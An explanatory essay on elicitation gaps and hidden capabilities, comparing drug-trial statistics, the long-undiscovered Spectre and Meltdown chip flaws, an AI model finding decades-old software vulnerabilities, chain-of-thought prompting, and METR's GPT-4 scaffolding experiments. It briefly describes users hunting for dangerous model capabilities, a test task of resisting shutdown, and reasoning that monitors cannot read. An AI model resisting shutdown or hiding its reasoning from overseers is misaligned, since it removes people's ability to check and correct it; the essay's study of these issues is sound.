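If none of n patients in a trial suffers a certain harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is approximately 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes this as the "rule of three". It comes from setting the probability of seeing no cases, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for the true rate p. For a trial of 1,000 patients the upper limit is 0.3%, so seeing no cases is still compatible with a drug that harms 3,000 people in every million.

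If a drug causes a particular harm in one patient in 5,000, the chance that a trial of 1,000 patients contains no case is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82%. If a million people later take the drug, about 200 of them will suffer the harm.

Many real trials are no larger than this. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 medicines that the European Union approved from 2011 to 2023. For about half of them, fewer than 1,000 people had taken the medicine before approval. A 1994 international guideline recommends at least 1,000 for medicines meant for long-term use against diseases that are not life-threatening, but it gives no reason for the number. The table applies the two formulas to the typical numbers of people exposed.

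| Type of medicine | People exposed before approval | Upper bound if nobody is harmed | Chance of missing a harm of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For rare diseases (median) | 333 | 0.9% | 94% |
| Guideline minimum | 1,000 | 0.3% | 82% |
| Not for rare diseases (median) | 1,787 | 0.17% | 70% |
| Vaccines (median) | 9,772 | 0.03% | 14% |

A company would have to give the drug to about 15,000 people to reduce the chance of missing this harm to 5%. Even then, doctors would have to recognize that the drug had caused a single case. They might do so for a very unusual injury, but they couldn't tell that the drug had caused one additional heart attack among 15,000 people.

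More patients also don't help if the trial is too short. Picato, a gel for a skin condition called actinic keratosis, reached the European market in 2012. Its developer had tested it on 1,165 people, more than the guideline asks for, but the longest exposure on record was three days. The gel was later associated with a higher rate of skin cancer and left the market in 2020. As Bouwman and colleagues point out, trials of that length could not have revealed the risk.

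The median number of people in trials of a new European medicine has fallen from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 since 2017. Bouwman and colleagues attribute the decline to more medicines for rare diseases and small groups of patients, and to faster routes to approval. Regulators accept the extra uncertainty because patients get new treatments sooner, and rely on monitoring after approval to find what the trials missed.

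### How regulators monitor medicines on sale

Much of the present system dates from the thalidomide disaster. Afterward, the United States began to require animal studies of risks to the fetus and to make manufacturers collect and report adverse events associated with their drugs. More than 100 countries now pool such reports through the World Health Organization and search them for signs of harm, according to Science-Based Medicine.

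Reports from doctors and patients cannot establish whether a drug caused an event, because patients were not assigned the drug at random. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of insulin. Doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when patients already have a higher risk of heart attack, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks that the disease would have caused anyway.

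Regulators therefore also order studies. Since 2005 the European Union has required a risk management plan for each new medicine. In the study by Bouwman and colleagues, 82% of the medicines came with extra monitoring, such as long-term follow-up or a study of pregnant women. In the United States, a 2007 law gave the FDA more power to require label changes and post-approval studies.

The effect of the American law is hard to judge. Doernberg and colleagues found that 20.7% of medicines approved before it took effect had a safety action within five years, compared with 14.4% of those approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the medicines with an action in that time, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Regulators may now be finding problems sooner, but other changes in the same period could also explain the shorter delay.

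The number of hazards found also depends on how hard people look. Mooghali and colleagues studied 52 cancer drugs. For 13 of them, the FDA had asked for a safety analysis as part of the study meant to confirm that the drug worked. Twelve of those 13 later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Closer monitoring may have revealed more problems, or the FDA may have asked for the analysis where it already suspected problems.

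The number of users also matters. Doernberg and colleagues found that medicines for rare diseases went much longer before their first safety action. These medicines aren't necessarily safer, since a hazard that affects one person in 5,000 may never show up if only 2,000 people take the drug. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety until many people have used the product.

### Patients and users of AI models

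The arithmetic of drug trials applies only partly to AI. Patients in a trial are roughly a sample of the people who will later take the drug. Volunteers may differ from other patients, but a side effect that occurs in one trial patient in 5,000 will occur in later patients at a similar rate. The estimate of 200 cases in a million depends on that similarity.

Users of an AI model are different because they search on purpose. Suppose that each of a million users has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a way to make a model do something it has never done before. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

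1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If that person publishes the method, the original rate of one in a million no longer matters, because anyone who wants the capability can then have it. A test that samples ordinary prompts could measure that tiny rate correctly without showing how people will use the model a year later.

New uses of drugs are a closer parallel than side effects, because doctors look for new uses, much as people look for new abilities in AI models. Sheskin tried thalidomide while looking for something to help one patient, and the later combination with dexamethasone resembles a model that gains an ability when somebody adds a tool. But doctors search slowly, because each attempt needs a patient with the right disease and often weeks of treatment. In *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations*, von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong observe that doctors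 who discover an off-label use apply it to their own patients but often have little incentive to promote it further. A programmer can test a new scaffold hundreds of times in a day and post the code that evening, so delays in AI are probably shorter than the four or five years found in medicine.

Drugs and AI models also differ in what their users intend. Patients don't try to get side effects, so the number of people a drug harms depends on how many take it and how often it causes harm. Some users of an AI model want a dangerous capability and will keep looking for it after the testers have stopped.

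## Spectre and Meltdown: a hazard that sat in processors for two decades

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two related sets of flaws in processor design that let a program read secrets it should not have been able to access. Billions of devices contained the flaws. People have searched computers for hidden weaknesses for far longer than they have searched AI models, yet they took more than 20 years to find these.

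### How a processor guesses ahead

A processor works much faster than the memory it reads from, so a value may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, *Spectre Attacks*, 2018). If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor guesses which way the program will go, saves a checkpoint and carries on. When the value arrives, the processor keeps the work if the guess was right, and otherwise discards it and returns to the checkpoint. Engineers call this speculative execution. In a related technique, out-of-order execution, the processor runs later instructions while an earlier one is still waiting.

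*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) traces out-of-order execution to an algorithm that Tomasulo developed in 1967. Effectively every Intel processor since 1995 has used the technique, according to the discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*. Chip makers came to depend on such methods because other ways of making chips faster were running out. According to a set of slides by Kocher, clock speeds had mostly reached their limit by 2004, and the delay in reading memory was not improving.

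Some traces of the discarded work remain in the processor. While following a wrong guess, the processor may copy data into its cache, a small, fast memory, where the data remains after the work is discarded. A program can read cached data faster than other data, so by timing its own reads it can tell which data the discarded work accessed. If the choice of data depended on a password, the timing reveals something about the password.

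Meltdown let a program read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and through it nearly everything in memory on most computers. The processor refused the forbidden reads, but only after it had used the data in work that it was about to discard. Lipp and colleagues read memory on one Intel chip at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with an error rate of 0.02%. They also recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser. Spectre makes another program leak its own secrets by inducing it to do speculative work that it would never do in a correct run. It is harder to exploit than Meltdown, but it affected chips from Intel, AMD and ARM.

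The figure of two decades is partly an inference. The researchers demonstrated Meltdown on Intel chips released as early as 2011 and concluded from the shared design that chips going back to 1995 were probably vulnerable too.

### Why testing missed the leak

The vulnerable chips gave correct answers. The usual definition of a computer's architecture covers what its instructions do and "ignores timing", according to the summary of a Turing lecture published by ISCA, a computer architecture conference. The computer scientist Mark Hill wrote that a machine could therefore be "completely correct" and still leak protected information.

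By Kaur's reasoning, those correct answers were no evidence of security, because a chip that leaked information through timing would pass such tests as easily as one that didn't.

Specialists had known for more than 20 years that performance features could expose secrets through timing. Lipp and colleagues say that industry and researchers accepted this as a "necessary evil". Both groups expected encryption developers to write programs that gave nothing away. Hackaday (2018) reported that a paper from the early 1990s had warned about fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. But people assumed that a processor's wrong guesses were harmless because it undid their results.

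In late April 2017, Jann Horn, a 22-year-old researcher at Google, began reading Intel's manuals to check whether the hardware could handle some demanding code he had written. According to *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018), the manuals stated that data fetched after a wrong guess would stay in the chip's memory. Horn realised that an attacker might be able to access that data. He reported the problem to Intel, AMD and ARM on June 1, about five weeks after he started reading (Horn, 2018).

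### Several discoveries within months

Three teams reported Meltdown independently, and two people reported Spectre. In December 2017, Paul Kocher told Intel what his group had found and learned that others had already reported the same flaws, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The flaws became public on January 3, 2018.

If researchers had always had the same small chance of finding the leak, this would be a remarkable coincidence. Suppose that discoveries came at random, at an average rate of one every 22 years. The chance of at least one more in the six months after Horn's report would be

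1 − e^(−0.5/22) ≈ 2%.

More likely, something had made the flaws easier to find. Anders Fogh, a security researcher who came close to finding Meltdown himself, thinks it was accumulated knowledge. In *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018), he recounts how researchers laid the foundation around 2005 with work on timing leaks from caches. In 2013, another group showed that a processor did much of the work of a forbidden read before blocking it. Further papers in 2016 showed that the mechanism for guessing also leaked information. By the end of that year, Fogh writes, the Meltdown bug was "surrounded on all sides", although most specialists did not believe it existed.

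Fogh's experience supports this account. He made the connection to speculative execution around the turn of 2017, months before Horn started reading the manuals. In March he pitched the idea to colleagues at Graz University of Technology, but they were sceptical and busy. He returned to the idea that summer, failed to read any kernel memory and published a negative result on July 28, eight weeks after Horn had reported the same flaw to Intel.

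The Graz team had a clue, which explains part of the coincidence. In 2017, programmers were rushing to add a security patch to Linux that seemed too minor to justify the effort. The team concluded that the technology companies must be hiding a much larger problem, the Taipei Times (2018) reported. Lipp and colleagues confirm that this activity, which followed Horn's report, prompted their investigation, and they also credit their conversations with Fogh. The Graz discovery is therefore weak evidence that the idea had become available to everyone. Kocher's group is a better example, because its members learned of the overlap with Google's work only after they had reported their own.

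Selection may also play a part, as it did with Rosenberg's inventions, because nobody keeps a list of the flaws that only one person found. Somebody may also have found these flaws earlier and kept quiet, since an attack leaves no trace in ordinary logs. On their website, the discoverers answer "We don't know" when asked whether anyone had already used the flaws.

### Repairing chips already sold

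The Linux patch, KAISER, blocked most of Meltdown, although the Graz researchers had designed it against a lesser problem. Operating systems had kept the kernel's memory in every program's address space, which saved time, and relied on the processor to block access. KAISER removes nearly all of that memory from the program's address space, so the processor has to switch between two sets of memory tables whenever a program calls the operating system and again when the call returns, as *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) explains.

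The slowdown depends on how often a program makes such calls. Suppose the switching adds 0.2 microseconds to each call. A program that makes 10,000 calls per second of work would take 0.2% longer, while one that makes a million would take 20% longer. A program that mostly does arithmetic would hardly slow down, but one that constantly reads files or handles network traffic could slow down a lot.

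More thorough repairs would have slowed computers more. Lipp and colleagues considered switching off out-of-order execution and called the effect on performance "devastating". Software makers could defend against one form of Spectre by inserting an instruction at every branch in a program to stop speculation, but Kocher and colleagues expected this to slow programs severely too. Every program would also need recompiling, a serious obstacle for old software.

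Patches could not fully repair the chips because the fault was in the circuits. Even with the KAISER patch, Intel's design required a few kernel memory locations to stay visible to programs. KAISER did not protect against Spectre, and Kocher and colleagues called any fix in software or in the chip's updatable internal code a stop-gap. They wrote that there was no way to know whether a given piece of code was safe on the processors then in use. A lasting solution needed new chips and a clearer agreement between hardware and software makers about what a processor may reveal.

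### How long software flaws survive

Spectre and Meltdown are a single case in hardware, but researchers have also measured how long flaws last in software. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 11 widely used open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox. For 5,436 security flaws, they measured the time from the code change that introduced the flaw to the change that fixed it. The mean was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Project means ranged from 758 days for the browser Chromium to 3,169 for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

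The lifetimes follow an exponential curve closely for up to about 5,000 days. The share of flaws still unfixed after t days is roughly

e^(−t/1,501).

About 9% of the flaws therefore lasted more than ten years. The curve also implies that around 22% of the remaining flaws disappear each year, whatever their age, so a flaw that has survived for eight years is about as likely to last another year as one introduced last week. This means that long use without trouble is a poor guide to whether an old flaw will soon be discovered.

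Other studies give different figures, mainly because they measure lifetimes differently. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) covers encryption libraries, and GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) covers open-source software more broadly. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites an earlier estimate by Li and Paxson.

| Study | Sample | Typical lifetime | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
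| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 5,436 flaws in 11 projects | Median 3.0 years, mean 4.1 | Small on average |
| *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* | 201 flaws in 3 encryption libraries | Median 4.2 years | Too short |
| *2020 State of the Octoverse* | Flaws in open-source software on GitHub | 4.2 years | Too long |
| Li and Paxson, cited in *What Happens When We Fuzz?* | Many open-source projects | Median of project medians, 1.2 years | Too short |

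GitHub's estimate is probably too high because flaw reports often list every earlier version of a program as affected, including versions that may not have had the flaw. Li and Paxson's method underestimated lifetimes by almost a year on average when Alexopoulos and colleagues tested it on 1,171 flaws whose origins were known. All four figures also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the true lifetimes are longer than any estimate based only on fixed flaws.

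There is little evidence that the previous generation of search tools shortened these lifetimes, although better tools should. From about 2016, open-source projects began to use modern fuzzers widely. These programs feed software huge numbers of semi-random inputs and check for crashes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected lifetimes to rise briefly as fuzzers turned up old flaws, and then to fall. In Linux they saw neither change. Across all the projects, the average age of a flaw when it was fixed rose by about 43 days a year.

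### Old flaws found by an AI model in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that many were 10 or 20 years old. The team gave the model a program's source code and a working copy in an isolated environment, with a short prompt asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, formed hypotheses and tested them by running the program. Separate runs started from different files so that they would not all find the same flaw.

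The oldest flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer report which pieces of a network message have arrived. The code checked one end of the reported range but not the other. This was normally harmless, but combined with a second error, it let an attacker crash the machine remotely. The flaw remained for 27 years, even though Shi, Zou and colleagues found in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* that OpenBSD became more secure overall between 1998 and 2020.

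A flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, is better evidence that the new tool differs from the old ones. It began as a programming error in 2003 and became a security flaw when developers reorganised the code in 2010. FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the flaw. It appears only when a single video frame has 65,536 separate parts, and real videos use a handful. The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

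A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

These gains came with a newer model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic used the same simple scaffold as in its earlier searches, and the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far worse at turning flaws into attacks. On Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg were discovered late, but the results don't show an elicitation gap in any older model.

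Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview's hacking ability before any general release, although it had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The model was already close to the maximum score on existing hacking benchmarks, so the testers tried it on real software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that Anthropic then limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, so that they could repair important systems first. At the time of the announcement, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found.

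### Testing for function and searching for misuse

Engineers can test whether a product works by listing what it should do and checking each item. They have no such list when looking for misuse, because an attacker may use any effect the product has. Even after discovering Spectre, Kocher and colleagues could not name every way a processor's wrong guess might leak data. They warned that protecting the cache alone would not be enough, since a secret could also affect how long a multiplication takes or how busy the connection to memory is.

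The chip makers' long failure to find Spectre and Meltdown is a poor guide to how long a dangerous ability might stay hidden in an AI model. AI developers already look for dangerous abilities before release, whereas until 2018, according to ISCA, customers had asked chip designers for little security beyond keeping programs' memory apart and supporting virtual machines.

The months after specialists began to suspect the leak are a closer comparison. Horn reported the flaw about five weeks after he started reading the manuals, while Fogh worked on the problem intermittently for more than half a year and published a failed attempt. The Graz team had a working attack on Intel chips but could not make Meltdown work on any of the ARM chips it tried, although ARM said that some of its processors were vulnerable. Testers who fail to find an ability in an AI model can likewise conclude wrongly that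 the model lacks it.

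## GPT-3 and step-by-step prompting

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and began giving outside users access to it that summer. The model had 175 billion parameters and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. To test its arithmetic, OpenAI's researchers showed it some solved problems and then gave it a new one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 was reliable at two-digit addition and usually right at three-digit addition, but got only 29% of two-digit multiplication problems right. Within two months, users had found a way to get better answers from the same model.

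### Reports from AI Dungeon

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. One version ran on GPT-3. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, players and other early users noticed in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed at simple multiplication when asked directly for the answer, but could succeed when they had a fictional character work through the problem one step at a time. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists Twitter posts from July 17 and threads on the message board 4chan in which players did this with Holo, a wise wolf from a series of Japanese novels.

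In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, another early report, Zach Robertson described using AI Dungeon to add up a list of numbers. He split the job between two sessions, one to pick out the first number on the list and one to keep a running total. The model managed small sums but struggled with large ones. Robertson found the right prompts so hard to write that he almost quit several times.

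These reports were weak evidence at the time. Players shared their best results, could ask again after a bad answer, and didn't report a success rate. One reader of Robertson's post warned that the most popular examples would be the ones where the human's contribution was hardest to see. Another reader tried Robertson's question and got a muddled reply.

Researchers had trained models to write out intermediate steps as early as 2017. Gamers on 4chan later discovered that GPT-3 would do this without further training. Reisner, a writer at The Atlantic, argued in April 2026 that the AI industry's "reasoning" models copy a trick the gamers invented, which gives the gamers slightly too much credit.

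### One problem and two prompts

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google tested the method in a controlled experiment and named it chain-of-thought prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they put eight solved arithmetic problems at the start of a prompt and then asked a new question. The standard version gave only the answer to each solved problem, while the chain-of-thought version also gave the reasoning that led to it.

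In one of their examples, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. With the standard prompt, the model answered 27. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it wrote out

23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9,

and gave the correct answer, 9.

Of the models the team tested, the method worked best on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps, from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters did not benefit. They wrote fluent but illogical steps and sometimes scored lower than they did without the method, so a researcher who had tried it only on small models would have concluded that it didn't work.

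### Why written steps help

A language model writes one token at a time and does a fixed amount of computation for each, however hard the question, as Labourdette explains in *The machine that writes to itself*. To answer the apple question directly, the model has to do the subtraction and the addition before it writes its first digit. If it writes down the 3 first, it can read that number when it works out the next step, much as a person writes down a carried digit. A model with L layers does L rounds of computation before it produces a one-token answer. If it first writes k tokens of reasoning, it can do up to

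(k + 1) × L

rounds, and each written token passes a result on to the next.

Gwern gives a second reason, which concerns errors. Suppose that a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability P, and any error spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

P^n.

A model that gets 90% of steps right will solve about 59% of five-step problems, and one that gets 99% right will solve about 95%. Writing the steps out turns one hard task into several easier ones, which raises the model's accuracy on each step. The same calculation suggests why small models gained so little. A model that gets only 60% of steps right will solve about 8% of five-step problems, even when it writes out every step.

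Wei and colleagues tested some of these explanations. In one test, models wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, with one dot for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Scores stayed about the same as with the standard prompt, so extra computation alone did not help. In another, models gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards. This did not help either, which suggests that the models used the steps to reach the answer and that the examples did more than remind them of relevant facts. When the researchers read 50 correct answers from LaMDA, another Google model, they found sound reasoning in 48.

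Although the method works well, GPT-3 did not use it unprompted. Gwern guesses that this is because people rarely write out every step of their working, so a model that has learned to imitate their text gives an answer at once.

### "Let's think step by step"

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples were not essential. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. They then gave the reasoning back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it wrote as its answer.

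"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tested the phrase "Let's think step by step" on text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model derived from GPT-3. Adding the phrase to the prompt raised the model's score from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems with several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

The wording made a large difference. "Let's think" on its own scored 57.5% on MultiArith, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than no phrase at all. Reynolds and McDonell had suggested a similar phrase about splitting the problem into steps in 2021, but had not measured its effect across different tasks. Their phrase scored 72.2%, so a phrase nearly as good as the best one had been in print for about a year.

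Combining methods raised scores further. PaLM scored 12.5% on GSM8K when asked directly and 43.0% with the phrase "Let's think step by step." Also having it write 40 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer raised its score to 70.1%.

Some of the apparent gains had little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the step-by-step phrase seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the prompt for the final answer was simply "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning and 52.3% with it, both close to chance. The original score was low mostly because the model gave answers in a form the scoring method could not use. Under the same check, the MultiArith score still rose from 22.7% to 79.3%.

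### What the 2020 model could do

These results came from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further, with data from as late as June 2021, and later classed as GPT-3.5. The largest GPT-3 model in the experiments by Wei and colleagues was the same version. Neither set of results therefore proves that the GPT-3 released in 2020 had a hidden ability to reason.

Kojima and colleagues also used MultiArith to test the original model and text-davinci-001, an earlier version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

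| Model | Question only | Eight examples, answers only | "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 (2020) | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the original GPT-3's score by 15.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the 61-point gain in text-davinci-002. Including examples with reasoning raised the score much more, by 36.2 points, from 8.1% to 44.3%.

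This is the fairest estimate of the elicitation gap, because both prompts contained eight examples and the answers-only prompt resembles how OpenAI tested arithmetic in 2020. It is still a reconstruction, since OpenAI's ten arithmetic tests at release did not include MultiArith and there is no official S0.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim of hidden ability. Without retraining, the original 2020 model could solve more than five times as many of these problems as a standard test would have shown. But it still failed on more than half of them, and there is no evidence that it could have matched the 78.7% score that made the phrase famous.

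Better prompts and further training each increased the gain from the other, so their contributions are hard to separate. The score rose by 84.9 points from the original model with answers-only examples to text-davinci-002 with reasoning. The better prompt accounts for 36.2 of those points if added before the training, but 59.3 if added afterwards.

Neither paper gives a GSM8K score for the unmodified 2020 weights, so the rise from 10.4% to 40.7% applies only to the later model. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on similar problems and reached 33%, or 55% with a second model that checked the solutions. The original model may well have had a gap on GSM8K too, but these figures cannot show how large it was.

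The best method also depended on the model. The original GPT-3 scored 44.3% with the examples and 19.0% with the phrase. It had learned only to continue text, which may be why it did better with examples to copy than with an instruction. text-davinci-001, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, scored 47.8% with the phrase and 36.8% with the examples. A tester who tried only one method would have underestimated one of the two models.

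Users found the method within two months of GPT-3's release, but Kojima and colleagues produced these figures for the original model almost two years after the release. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could have typed the prompts on the first day. The discovery did not have to wait for another invention, as the laser did for suitable fiber.

Even 44.3% is only the best result in these experiments. OpenAI has since replaced the original GPT-3 base model with *davinci-002* and never published the original weights, so outsiders cannot find out how well the 2020 model would do with newer methods.

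### Chess in 2023

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues text instead of holding a conversation. Within days, hobbyists discovered that it could play chess. They gave it the moves of an unfinished game in standard notation, and it wrote the next move. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who plays casually, reported that the model could beat him, whereas GPT-4 could not finish a game without making illegal moves.

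*Debunking the Chessboard*, which draws on hundreds of games between GPT models and chess engines, puts the model's rating at about 1750 Elo. On the Elo scale, the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the share of points that the stronger player will win:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An earlier post, *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, estimated that ChatGPT played at a rating of around 1000 with a suitable prompt. At the time, people were sharing videos of its illegal moves as comedy. If the two models' ratings can be compared directly, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would take about 99% of the points against ChatGPT.

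That difference does not measure an elicitation gap, because the two models were trained differently. The earlier post's author later added a note that it understated ChatGPT's ability, and cited a rating of 1800 to 2000 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The note credits one model with what a related model can do, which is the same mistake people make with GPT-3.

An experiment from November 2024 is better evidence, because only the prompt changed. The blogger Dynomight had found that chat models were terrible at chess, and suspected that the conversation format was part of the cause. Willison (2024) reports that Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by improving the prompt. One of the most effective changes was including three examples of the expected input and output.

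The skill also had a plausible explanation. OpenAI has said that GPT-4's training data included chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, and it may have used similar data for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Someone who knew what was in the training data would have had good reason to test for chess before release, but outside users had to find the skill by trying it.

### Training models to reason

Developers soon began training models to reason step by step, and by 2023, according to Gwern, training on examples of written reasoning was standard. Today's reasoning models learn during training to produce a chain of thought, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that this makes them more accurate on reasoning tasks. A test before release now measures most of the gain that GPT-3's users had to discover, although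 letting a model reason for longer can still raise its score.

The 2022 scores are therefore a poor guide to how much a new prompt would improve a current model's performance. They still show how much a test could miss when nobody had yet thought to include the method.

Training a model to write out its reasoning also gives testers something to read, but Mitchell warns that the text may not match what happens inside the model. Newer designs may leave testers even less to read. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. Such a model can improve its answers through extra steps that neither its users nor its testers see.

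## Finished models improved by outsiders: GPT-4 in 2024 and later cases

Step-by-step prompting is only one way to improve a finished model. In March 2024, METR, which tests what AI models can do, tried to measure how much several kinds of improvement would add together. It wanted a rough figure for the safety margin, because a developer, or anyone who steals the weights, can keep improving a model between rounds of tests.

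METR put together 195 tasks in 12 groups. Some were practical, such as building a small web server, repairing a faulty computer system or keeping a program running while another program tried to shut it down. Questions and reasoning puzzles made up about 60% of the total weight. The researchers ran several versions of GPT-4 in four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

- The basic scaffold let the model run commands on a computer and do little else.
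- The second used OpenAI's own message format for calling tools.
- The third added tools for browsing the web, editing files, viewing images and organising its reasoning.
- In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings picked one.

Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, by which point extra tokens had stopped helping.

With the basic scaffold, GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks before post-training, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR's tools, prompts and reward model raised the June version's score to 38%. OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 25 percentage points, compared with eight from METR's work. The 25-point gain is roughly as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

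### A large gap before training and a small one after it

Even the first public version of GPT-4 had been through post-training, so the 25 points are not a late discovery. They show what a developer would miss by testing a model too early. METR advised fine-tuning a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before evaluating it.

The eight points are closer to the elicitation gap, and METR did not find them statistically significant. Both scores had a margin of error of about 6 points. If the two errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be

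√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points,

so the real gain could be anything from about zero to 16 points. The true range is probably somewhat narrower, because both set-ups attempted the same tasks. Even so, the experiment can't rule out a gap that would raise the success rate by half.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once the developer has trained it competently as an agent, though it expected substantial room for improvement to remain. Some features of the experiment probably made the gains look too large. For example, METR had favoured tasks on which it expected these agents to differ, and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Other features probably made the gains look too small, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service and the tasks did not test dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have trained the model less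 on those abilities, which would leave more for others to find.

A scaffold can also lower a model's score. METR ran the same model in two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of a design called ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own basic scaffold. A tester who had used either one would have underestimated the model's abilities by more, without knowing it.

### Converting gains into training compute

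Eight points on METR's tasks are hard to compare with eight points on a mathematics test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement from a plain model. If C is the compute that went into the model, and C′ is the compute that a plain model would need to match the improved one, the gain is

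C′ / C.

Google's PaLM models provide an example. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the version with 62 billion parameters did better with chain-of-thought prompting than the version with 540 billion did without it. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the compute was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The gain was therefore at least

540 / 62 ≈ 9.

Often there is no convenient pair of models, and the researchers have to interpolate. In one case, about 200 times more training compute had raised a mathematics score by 20 points, and a better way of checking solutions had raised it by 8. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, the better checking was worth

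200^(8/20) ≈ 8

times the compute.

The same method gives a rough compute equivalent for METR's results. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. If that tenfold increase added 25 points on METR's tasks, then OpenAI's post-training was also equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute, and METR's eight-point gain was equivalent to a factor of 10^(8/25), or about two. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so these figures show only that METR's gain was much smaller than OpenAI's.

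Davidson and colleagues surveyed published improvements and found that matching the gain from most of them by scaling up training would take more than five times the compute, and for some more than 20 times. Any extra training the improvements needed usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. They estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Some improvements also made each answer much more expensive to produce.

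| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
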